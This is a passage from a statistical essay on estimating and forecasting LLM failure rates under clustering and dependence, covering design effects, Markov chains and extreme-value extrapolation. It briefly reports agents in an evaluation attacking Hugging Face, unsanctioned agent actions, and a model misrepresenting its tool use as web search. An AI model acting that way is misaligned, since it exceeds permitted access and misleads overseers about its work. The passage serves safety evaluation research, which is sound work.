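If the first turn fails with probability p, the long-run failure rate, and a turn that follows a success fails with probability a, the chance that a 20-turn conversation has no failures is (1 − p)(1 − a)¹⁹, or 97.9%.

| | Independent turns | Markov chain |
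|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per turn | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Failures per 1,000 conversations of 20 turns | 40 | 40 |
| Conversations with at least one failure | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Average failures in an affected conversation | 1.02 | 1.9 |

At a fixed average rate, dependence almost halves the share of conversations with a failure. But self-conditioning is unlikely to leave the average rate fixed. Suppose each conversation starts afresh, with a 0.1% chance of failure on the first turn. If failures did not affect later turns, every turn would have a 0.1% chance of failure, and 2.0% of conversations would contain one. Raising b to 50% leaves that 2.0% unchanged, because b matters only after a failure. But it nearly doubles the number of failures, because the failure rate rises to 0.15% on the second turn and soon approaches 0.2%. A test using only single-turn conversations would correctly predict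 how many conversations contain a failure, but only about half of the failures.

Estimating b is difficult when failures are rare. A sample of 10,000 turns would contain about 20 failures. If ten of them were each followed by another failure, the exact 95% interval for b would run from 27% to 73%, which corresponds to a variance factor between 1.7 and 6.3.

A sample with no failures contains no information about b. If 3,000 turns of a long session all succeed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on a. The bound on the long-run failure rate is then 0.2% if b is 50%, about 1% if b is 90%, and 9% if b is 99%. Laban and Hayashi's description of models that get lost and do not recover corresponds to b close to 100%.

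### Repeated failure or a difficult conversation

Failures can also follow one another because some conversations are difficult throughout. Suppose that in one conversation out of 250, the model fails on each turn independently with probability 0.5, and that it never fails in the others. The failure rate is again 0.2%. The next turn fails 50% of the time after a failure and 0.1% of the time after a success, the same rates as in the Markov chain. But 0.4% of 20-turn conversations contain a failure, compared with 2.1% in the chain, and the design effect is 10.5 instead of 2.8.

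An evaluator can distinguish the two patterns by comparing turns further apart. In the Markov chain, the correlation falls to 0.25 two turns apart and 0.001 ten turns apart, while in the difficult conversations it stays at 0.5. A thousand turns of one session therefore give about as much information about the failure rate as 330 independent turns under the Markov chain, but only about as much as two if the difficulty is constant. Starting a new conversation can end a streak that the earlier text caused, but it will not make a difficult topic easier.

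Real conversations may have both kinds of dependence, and changes that last for several turns. A *hidden Markov model* allows for this by assuming that a conversation moves between unobserved states with different failure rates. HIP-LLM, from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assumes a fresh session for each task. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, drops that assumption and uses a hidden Markov model. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions in continuous conversations, one for reasoning and one for coding.

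They compared versions of the model with one to four states by how well each predicted the last 30% of outcomes. A single state means that outcomes do not depend on their order. The single-state version predicted best for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning. For the other two conversations, three states did better, but they made the observed outcomes only 1.2 and 1.3 times as probable as a single state did, which is very weak evidence of dependence. In simulated data with strong dependence, the three-state version predicted best by a wide margin, so the method can detect strong dependence. The benchmark questions were unrelated to one another, which may explain why errors did not carry over from one to the next.

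The paper also argues that ignoring dependence produces overconfident estimates, because the three-state model gave a wider credible interval for Claude's reasoning than a model that treats outcomes as independent. The three-state model's interval was 22 percentage points wide, and 23 points wide after the researchers shuffled the outcomes to remove any effect of order. On simulated independent data, its interval was about 15 points wide, while the independent model's was under three. The extra width therefore seems to come mainly from the three-state model's flexibility.

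### Allowing for doubt about independence

Engineers faced the same problem in conventional software. The inputs that trigger a bug often lie close together, so software that controls a physical process can fail repeatedly while its inputs pass through that region. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues credit Strigini with showing in 1996 that assuming independence can make reliability claims misleading in such cases. In the same year, Chen and Mills introduced a two-state Markov model for software testing. In 2000, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi published a more general framework for correlated runs and showed how the correlation makes failures cluster.

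These models require the engineer to specify a form of dependence. In 2023, Salako and Zhao instead derived conservative Bayesian bounds that allow for doubt about whether tests are independent.

A simplified example shows how much a small doubt about independence can matter. An evaluator runs ten conversations of 100 turns each and sees no failures. Suppose the failure rate is either 0.1% or 1%, and the two seem equally likely beforehand. If all 1,000 turns are independent, the probability that the rate is 1% falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that all the turns in a conversation succeed or fail together. The probability that the rate is 1% is then about 10%, because if each conversation counts as only one observation, ten without a failure would be unsurprising at either rate.

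Longer conversations without a failure can even raise the probability of the higher rate, which reaches 48% with 1,000 turns in each of the ten conversations. If turns were independent, so many successes would be extremely unlikely at either rate, so the evaluator should conclude that turns are almost certainly dependent. Ten dependent conversations then provide little evidence about the rate. This result holds only if the evaluator has ruled out a rate close to zero. An evaluator who thought such a rate possible would take the successes as evidence for it, so such bounds depend on the prior as well as on the doubt about independence.

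### The run as the unit

An evaluator can avoid modelling the dependence between steps by scoring each conversation or run as a single unit, which fails if anything in it was unacceptable. Independence is more plausible for runs than for steps, provided each run starts from the same reset state and shares no memory with the others. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary, because an agent may issue two commands separately or combine them. Some failures, such as deleting a customer's database, ruin a run even if they happen only once.

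Zhao makes a similar argument about language model services. In his example of a billing assistant, one trial is a whole conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends with an answer, a transfer to staff, abandonment or a set limit on length. For agents, he suggests the trial may be the complete mission, with stated rules for when it ends and what is reset afterwards. The score has to count unacceptable actions along the way, even if the final answer looks correct.

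Zhao still wants evaluators to record the order of turns, the boundaries of conversations and any state that carries over, so that they can compare different models of dependence. His proposal is a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole. A failure rate per run doesn't show when failures start or whether the agent recovers, and it depends on how long the runs are. If each step has a 0.1% chance of starting a failure, 2.0% of 20-step runs will contain one, compared with 18% of 200-step runs. A rate from short test runs would therefore be too low for longer runs in deployment.

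In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 agent runs. If the actions had been distributed across runs at random, they would have affected about 18 runs on average. They affected 8.2% of runs, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent. Treating the actions as 19 separate failures would overstate both the number of affected runs and the amount of evidence.

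Even whole runs are not independent trials if agents can communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Treating the agents as 1,200 independent trials would give a rate of 58%, with a margin of error of three percentage points. But agents that read about the attack from others were more likely to get the chance to join it, and a second group of 1,200 might produce no attack. The whole incident is therefore one observation when estimating how often such groups attack.

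## From an evaluation sample to deployment scale

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know how many failures to expect in the next ten million queries, how far the actual number could differ from that forecast, and how likely it is that any failure will occur. Clustering leaves the expected number unchanged but widens the range around it. At a known average failure rate, it also lowers the chance of at least one failure.

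### The expected number of failures

The usual forecast of failures in deployment is the number of queries times the estimated failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses this rule and states that the rule assumes independent outputs under fixed conditions, although independence affects only the precision of the forecast.

In that paper, the small model Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers at a rate of 5,361 per 100,000 queries, based on 9,000 outputs, 100 for each of 90 prompts. If all the outputs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4,900 to 5,800. If each prompt either always or never produced a harmful answer, there would be only 90 independent observations, and the interval would be about 700 to 10,000. The right interval is probably between these two, and the paper acknowledges that intervals based on independence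 may be too narrow. The prompts came from a benchmark of risky requests, so these figures don't apply to ordinary traffic.

A larger deployment does not reduce this uncertainty. In the earlier evaluation of 200 templates, 0.4% of queries failed, which implies 40,000 failures in ten million queries. The interval that allows for clustering runs from 17,000 to 63,000, while the naive one runs from 28,000 to 52,000. As a percentage of the estimate, both intervals are as wide as they were in the original sample.

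### How much the count itself varies

Even if the evaluator knew the failure rate exactly, the number of failures in deployment would vary by chance. Suppose 1,000 applications send 10,000 queries each, the failure rate is one in 100,000, and ρ is 0.001. The expected number of failures is 100. If the queries were independent, the standard deviation would be √100, or 10. With clustering, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.001, or about 11, so the standard deviation is √(100 × 11), or about 33.

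Under the beta-binomial model, only about 24 of the 1,000 applications would have any failures, and those would average about four each. The total number of failures would be between about 45 and 175 in 95% of such deployments, compared with 81 to 120 if the queries were independent.

In a test with 50 queries per application, a ρ this small would give a design effect of only 1.05. Distinguishing ρ from zero would take a very large number of applications, so an evaluator could easily overlook it.

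### The chance of at least one failure

The next table uses the same 1,000 applications and the same ρ but a lower failure rate. The clustered figures for the chance of any failure again assume a beta distribution.

| Failure rate | Expected failures | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, clustered | Chance of any failure, independent | Chance of any failure, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
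| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 33 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 | nearly 100% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 63% | 21% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.5% | 2.4% |

At one in ten million, assuming independence makes the range of counts too narrow and the chance of any failure three times too high. Both errors have the same cause, because

expected failures = chance of any failure × average number of failures when there are any.

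The expected number of failures is 1 whether or not failures cluster. It equals the chance of at least one failure times the average number of failures when any occur. Independent failures usually occur alone, so that average is 1.6 and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Clustered failures occur about five at a time, so the chance of at least one can be only 21%. Clustering makes it more likely that a deployment has either no failures or many. The chance of ten or more failures is 2.8% with clustering and about one in nine million without it.

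Papers on rare failures often use the scale of deployment to argue that such failures will happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties". *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly expects events that developers never observed to become prominent in deployment. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They approximate the daily chance of at least one harmful output by the expected number, which is 1, but this approximation works only when the expected number is small. The chance is about 63% if the queries are independent, and lower if harmful outputs cluster.

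Whether a rare failure eventually becomes certain depends on whether growth adds new clusters. Suppose each application has a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty, faulty applications fail on 0.1% of queries, and the others never fail. The average rate is again one in ten million and ρ is again 0.001, but the chance of any failure among 1,000 applications is 9.5%. Sending more queries through the same applications would not raise it above that. With 10,000 applications, the chance would be 63%.

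These comparisons all hold the average failure rate fixed. In practice the evaluator has to estimate it, and a test with no failures leaves higher rates plausible if its queries are clustered than if they are independent. Suppose the test covers 100 applications with 1,000 queries each and finds no failures, and that before the test the evaluator considered every average failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. The deployment will have 10,000 new applications with 1,000 queries each. If queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is 1 − 100,001/10,100,001, or about 99%. If each application either always or never fails, the chance is 1 − 101/10,101, also about 99%. Clustering weakens the evidence from the test, but it also reduces the number of independent opportunities for failure in deployment, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel.

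They do not cancel if deployment clusters are larger than test clusters. If the same ten million queries are spread over 1,000 applications, the second figure falls to 91%. The uniform prior makes all these figures high, but comparing them shows that an evaluator who estimated the rate as though the test queries were independent would be wrong to lower the chance of failure to account for clustered deployment.

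### Prediction intervals

A *prediction interval* is a range for the number of failures that will occur, whereas a confidence interval is a range for the underlying rate. It has to include the error in the estimated rate as well as the variation in deployment. Let T be the number of failures in N future queries and p̂ the estimated rate from n test queries. The forecast error is

T − Np̂ = (T − Np) − N(p̂ − p).

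If deployment uses new clusters, the two parts are independent and their variances add:

Var(T − Np̂) = N²p(1 − p) × (1/N_eff + 1/n_eff).

Here n_eff is the effective sample size of the test, and N_eff is the same quantity for the deployment, N divided by its own design effect. For the 200-template evaluation, with ρ = 0.05 and a deployment of ten million queries, the forecast of 40,000 failures has these approximate 95% prediction intervals:

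| How deployment spreads its queries | N_eff | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 1,000 new templates | 20,000 | 15,000 to 65,000 |
| Evenly over 100 new templates | 2,000 | 4,000 to 76,000 |
| Evenly over the same 200 templates | not applicable | 28,000 to 52,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the test when there are 1,000 new templates, but from deployment when there are 100, even though each of those 100 will have 100,000 queries. In the last row, the templates are fixed, so there is no uncertainty from drawing new ones. The resulting interval happens to match the naive interval for the expected count.

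These intervals also assume a normal distribution, which fits poorly when a few templates produce most of the failures. The true distribution has a longer upper tail, so the upper limits are probably too low. Simulating from a hierarchical model avoids this problem. Each run draws a and b from their posterior distribution, then a failure rate for each future cluster, then the number of failures in each cluster. The interval spans the middle 95% of the total failure counts across many runs.

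Neither the formula nor the simulation accounts for a fault that affects every cluster at once, so the evaluator would have to add the variation from such a fault separately.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

A failure count of zero is a poor basis for any of these forecasts. Jones and colleagues instead use each query's elicitation probability, which can be above zero even if every sampled output was acceptable.

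Angell and colleagues show that testing one output per request can miss many failures. They gave five models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. When the models produced one output per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of these answers may have been safe but misjudged as harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, independently each time, 63% of requests with only safe outputs would appear to have produced a harmful answer.

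Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the elicitation probabilities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model produces one output for each of n queries.

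All three depend on the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test may not contain. The method therefore extrapolates from the highest probabilities in the test. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with scores above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that for many distributions the highest of a large number of independent draws follows a Gumbel distribution. In the upper tail, ln S is then roughly a straight line:

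ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

−ln n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The paper's final formula appears to have a sign error, because it has −b where the preceding line implies +b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use the version derived here. Converting the score back into a probability gives

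−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a),

so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Extending the line applies the same factor at each further tenfold step, which gives 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. With the opposite sign on b, the formula would give about 99% for the first point instead of one in a million.

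### Results on Claude models

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, Jones and colleagues used a model without safety training to write 100,000 queries designed to elicit one piece of harmful information. They measured the probability of a specific harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained as assistants. They then fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with the results for larger sets, most of which had 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

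The alternative was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, yet 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so its errors were usually overestimates, which are safer than underestimates.

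Forecasts were better for larger probabilities. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and counted those that contained a key term, such as an ingredient. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the evaluation sample but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the increase past 50% in 75% of cases.

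These results provide little evidence about how the method performs on new clusters. The main experiment used the same instruction to write all the queries for a given substance and sampled them independently. The test and deployment sets were different parts of the same collection. This setup meets the method's assumptions, but the results show only that the method can make forecasts for more queries of the same kind.

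Another experiment had natural clusters. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts from 21 domains, such as medicine and sales, combined with 15 tones and nine combinations of other settings. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude, but a random sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include all 21 domains. A harder test would be to fit the line to 20 domains and forecast the highest probability in the remaining one.

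The deployment sets were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is twice as far on that scale as the largest extrapolation they tested, and a rare kind of query could appear at any point in that range.

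### The highest score among dependent queries

The line estimates how common high-risk queries are in the whole population. Using Q(n) to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment also assumes that the n queries are independent. If queries from one template have similar scores, the deployment contains fewer than n independent chances of a very high score.

The same problem arises with floods. Ten days of high water after one storm are ten observations above the flood level but only one flood. In 1983 the statistician Ross Leadbetter gave a general treatment using the *extremal index*, θ, a number between 0 and 1. For a long sequence of dependent observations, provided that those far apart are nearly independent,

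P(highest score ≤ u) ≈ exp[−θnS(u)].

If dependent observations have an extremal index of θ, the highest of n of them behaves like the highest of θn independent ones. Independent observations have a θ of 1. When θ is above zero, 1/θ is usually the average number of observations above a high threshold in each cluster that has any. If high-risk queries come in clusters of ten, θ is 0.1. In the example with elicitation probabilities, the worst of 100,000 queries would then have a forecast probability of Q(10,000), or 0.2%, instead of 1.7%.

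The same reasoning applies to the chance of any failure among the 1,000 applications. At one in ten million, affected applications have about 4.2 failures each, so θ is 1/4.2, or about 0.24. With one expected failure, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%.

θ describes how high scores group in the limit as the threshold rises, which can differ from the grouping seen at lower thresholds. Queries may reach moderate scores together but extreme scores separately. An evaluator who estimates θ from the ten highest scores in a test is therefore also extrapolating from the grouping at those scores to the grouping at higher ones.

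### If the ten highest scores share a template

Replacing n by θn helps only if the line is right, and clustering in the test can distort the line. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. If θ is 0.1, however, typically about one query in 100 exceeds the highest score, so the method underestimates that rate.

Suppose the 1,000 test queries come from 20 templates with 50 queries each, and the ten highest scores all come from one template. Their elicitation probabilities range from 0.008% to 0.01%. Because these are close together, the line is very steep, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is only about 0.015%. But the line describes differences between queries in one template, and provides almost no information about templates outside the test. If one template in 1,000 had elicitation probabilities of 50%, a deployment with 2,000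 templates would probably include at least one, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

The forecast can also be too high. If small wording changes have large effects within the top template, the line will be shallow, and the forecast could exceed anything that template or any other can produce. Another sample of 20 templates might leave out the top template and give a completely different line.

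One remedy is to keep only the highest score from each template and forecast the highest score over a given number of new templates, similar to how hydrologists treat floods. The test and deployment should have about the same number of queries per template, because a template's highest score tends to rise with more queries. This approach also needs many more than 20 templates. With only 20, the ten highest scores would be half the sample and would hardly represent the extreme tail. A cluster bootstrap that fits a new line to each resample can measure the uncertainty.

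### Later tests of the extrapolation

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the worst-query forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat. The score was based on the probability that a response began with an offensive word. Across eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low every time. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest result among another 2,050 prompts.

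Forecasts can be too high or too low. Placing the highest of M test scores at a survival probability of 1/(M + 1) makes the line too steep on average. In Jones and colleagues' analysis, a steep line means that scores rise quickly with the number of queries, so forecasts tend to be too high. This may be why their forecasts usually were. Separately, the forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than a straight line implies, or if deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test missed.

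Schwarzer and Niekum studied the effect of a kind of query missing from the test set, using a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. No line fitted to the ordinary prompts could reliably predict the attacks. They therefore trained the model to make its worst results more predictable, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They tested this only on new sets containing the same kinds of prompt as the training data.

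Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference, which required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found that harmless rewording could change a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Their worst-query forecasts were accurate on unseen queries, but the test used a random split of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. Most queries in the test set therefore had paraphrases in the set used for fitting.

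Predictions from an evaluation sample can be too low when the new queries are harder. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the severity of factual errors by 21 models and used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.44, but only four were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and the rest were all too low. Wang found that the severity distribution had much the same slope for easy and hard questions, but that harder questions raised the number of errors at every level of severity. The size of that increase could not be estimated from the easy questions.

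### Comparing forecasts with production

The most direct test compares a forecast with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write another. Automated graders estimated how often the new responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and later applied the same rules to real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

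Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They also tested a baseline that assumed each category would keep the previous model's rate. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but had no advantage on average. It was more useful in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in eight.

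Sampling error explains little of the largest error. In a sample of 700,000 responses, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would be about 250 cases, with a margin of error of roughly 13% if the cases were independent. Even a design effect of ten would raise the margin only to about 40%. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to its own production conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the conversations were not the main source of error. They attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the production system, and estimate that without these the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Simulating more conversations would not have corrected for them.

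Past forecast errors can help set a realistic prediction interval. Suppose a simulation of 300,000 responses contains 75 failures, or 25 per 100,000. The forecast for ten million future responses is then 2,500 failures, with a binomial margin of about 23%, or a range of 1,900 to 3,100. If similar forecasts have often been wrong by a factor of two, a range of 1,250 to 5,000 is more credible. Twenty categories from a few releases are limited evidence for such a range, particularly because one environmental fault can affect several categories.

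Williams and colleagues used binomial formulas for both error bars and forecast scores. The error bars are reasonable for the traffic log they used, because they sampled responses uniformly, but less suitable for later traffic. In a typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models, although changes to the system prompt and other settings may explain part of this.

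Independence also affects their claim about unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind with at least ten cases in about 700,000 responses. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286% would produce 20 cases on average. The chance of seeing fewer than ten would be 0.5% if cases were independent, but about 9% if they came in groups of five. Uniform sampling makes such groups unlikely unless one source or a temporary fault accounts for many responses.

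This method is unlikely to find much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing such a failure if the failures were independent, and a smaller chance if they clustered.

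## Choosing which queries to sample and what to report

An evaluator can use a test budget to sample more clusters or more queries from each cluster. A query from a new cluster usually adds more information, but it can take more work, because someone may have to write a template, set up an application or get a customer's permission.

### How many queries per cluster

Let each new cluster cost c₁ and each query, including judging its output, cost c₂. A test with K clusters of m queries each costs C = K(c₁ + c₂m). The variance of the estimated failure rate is p(1 − p)(1 − ρ + ρm)/(Km). Replacing K with C/(c₁ + c₂m) turns this into

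[p(1 − p)/C] × [c₁(1 − ρ)/m + c₂ρm + c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ)].

Only the first two terms in the second bracket depend on m. One falls as m grows and the other rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of queries per cluster is

m = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

The budget determines how many clusters the evaluator can afford, but not how many queries each should have. With a budget of 10,000, a cost of 20 per cluster and 1 per query, and a ρ of 0.1, the best m is about 13:

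| Queries per cluster | Clusters | Total queries | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 476 | 476 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,430 |
| 13 | 303 | 3,939 | 1,790 |
| 25 | 222 | 5,550 | 1,630 |
| 100 | 83 | 8,300 | 760 |

A rough guess at ρ is good enough for planning. An evaluator who uses 13 queries per cluster still gets 73% of the best possible effective sample size if ρ is 0.01, and 84% if it is 0.5. If having experts judge the outputs raises the cost of a query from 1 to 5, the best number of queries per cluster, m, falls to six.

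Aliaga and Ren use this formula for household surveys in developing countries in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (2006). Adding a cluster cost ten times as much as an interview in Cambodia and 52 times as much in Togo. Aliaga and Ren calculate ρ as (D − 1)/(m − 1), where D is the design effect of an earlier survey, and an evaluator could do the same with an earlier test. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives an equivalent rule for medical trials.

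Making clusters larger cannot always make up for having too few. In an example from *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a study with 14 clusters and a ρ of 0.10 needs 51 people per cluster to keep the likely error within 10%. If ρ is 0.15, 14 clusters of any size are not enough, but 20 clusters of 28 people are.

### Finding a failure-prone cluster

Sometimes the aim is to find a faulty template or application, rather than to estimate the average rate. Suppose 1% of clusters are faulty and fail on a share f of their queries, while the rest never fail. A faulty cluster has at least one failure in m queries with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. For a fixed budget, the expected number of faulty clusters found is proportional to

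[1 − (1 − f)ᵐ]/(c₁ + c₂m).

The best m now depends on how often a faulty cluster fails. With the same budget and costs as before:

| Failure rate of a faulty cluster | Best queries per cluster | Clusters tested | Chance of finding a faulty one | Chance with 13 queries per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 476 | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 4 | 416 | 98% | 95% |
| 10% | 15 | 285 | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 57 | 129 | 43% | 31% |

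An evaluator worried about broken templates should therefore try many templates briefly, while milder faults require more queries in each.

A search can also proceed in stages, with more queries sampled from the clusters where the first stage found a failure. Suppose faulty clusters fail on 10% of queries and ordinary ones on 0.1%. With 15 queries in each of 285 clusters, about two faulty clusters and four ordinary ones will have a failure. Sampling another 30 queries from each of those six would use less than 2% of the budget. A faulty cluster would have a 96% chance of at least one more failure, and an ordinary one a 3% chance.

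These extra queries come from clusters that have already failed, so including them in the overall failure rate would make it too high. The same happens if the evaluator starts with clusters that customers have complained about. An estimate of the average rate should use only the randomly chosen first round, or weight each query to account for how likely it was to be sampled.

### Sampling from logs

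In a traffic log, sampling a query from a new user often takes no more work than sampling another from a user already in the sample. The best m is then one, and the evaluator can draw queries at random from the whole log. Sampling by user or application makes sense when each one requires separate work, such as obtaining consent or rebuilding the application's tools.

How the evaluator picks users determines which failure rate the sample estimates. If every user is equally likely to be selected and contributes m queries, the sample's failure rate estimates the average of the users' rates. To estimate the rate per query, the evaluator can select users with probability proportional to their traffic and still take m queries from each. If a user sent M_c of the log's M queries, K draws select that user K × M_c/M times on average, and each selection includes a given query from that user with probability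 m/M_c. Every query in the log therefore appears in the sample Km/M times on average.

Very large users need separate treatment. In the earlier example, 900 users send ten queries each and one sends 1,000. A hundred draws in proportion to traffic would select the heavy user about ten times. It is simpler to include that user automatically, sample the others at random, and weight the heavy user's failure rate by 10% and the others' by 90%. The same approach suits the 29 clients that dominate the Alibaba log.

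The evaluator should draw queries from across each user's history, since a fault may last only a few days. For a query from late in a conversation, the evaluator should also include all the earlier turns.

Traffic shares change over time, so an evaluator using last quarter's log should check whether any large application has since started or stopped sending queries, or changed its system prompt. For household surveys, Aliaga and Ren similarly recommend making a new list of households in each selected area before choosing whom to interview, because census counts are often years old.

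### Missing identifiers and privacy

Sampling by user requires a log that identifies users. LMSYS-Chat-1M does not, so nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate per user or a confidence interval clustered by user. WildChat has IP addresses, which are an imperfect substitute for user IDs. If one person appears under several addresses, correlated queries end up in different clusters, and the clustered standard error is too small. Several people sharing an address is less of a problem, because each person's queries are still in one cluster and the standard error accounts for their correlation.

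If the data has no user identifiers, an evaluator can cluster by conversation or group prompts that share the same opening text. Either choice leaves out some of the correlation between one person's separate conversations, and the evaluator should report this limitation.

Privacy rules may prevent a company from sharing conversations or from linking conversations from the same person. If people can opt out of having their conversations reviewed, the sample will exclude those who do, and they may use the model differently.

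However, outsiders do not need the conversations to check a clustered standard error. The sum of squared excesses in its formula expands to

Σ(k_c − m_c p̂)² = Σk_c² − 2p̂ Σk_c m_c + p̂² Σm_c²,

where k_c is the number of failures in cluster c and m_c its number of queries. A company could publish these three totals, along with the numbers of queries and failures, without a separate entry for any user. Outsiders could then recalculate the interval, though they would still have to trust the company's judgments and its grouping of queries.

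### Holding out whole clusters

Evaluators often hold back part of a sample to check a forecast or a fix. To test whether a result carries over to new templates, they need to hold back all the queries from some templates, because queries chosen at random would mostly share templates with the queries used for fitting.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) applied this principle to safety prompts. They divided the prompts into five parts, keeping all prompts with the same intent together, and predicted the failures in each part from the other four. They also used the outcomes of a first test to balance the parts, which may have made them more alike than new groups of prompts would be.

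A single held-out set can be too small to be useful. If an evaluator holds back 40 templates with 50 queries each, and ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 580. At a failure rate of 0.4%, the standard error is 0.26 percentage points, too large to distinguish that rate reliably from 0.8%. The evaluator can instead rotate the held-out set, as Broadwater and Broadwater did, so that every cluster is used once for checking.

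To support a claim about future traffic, the evaluator should also hold out queries from the most recent weeks and from some new customers. If a developer rewrites a system prompt after reading the failures in a held-out cluster, the evaluator can no longer use that cluster as a fair test of the new version.

### Repeating the same prompt

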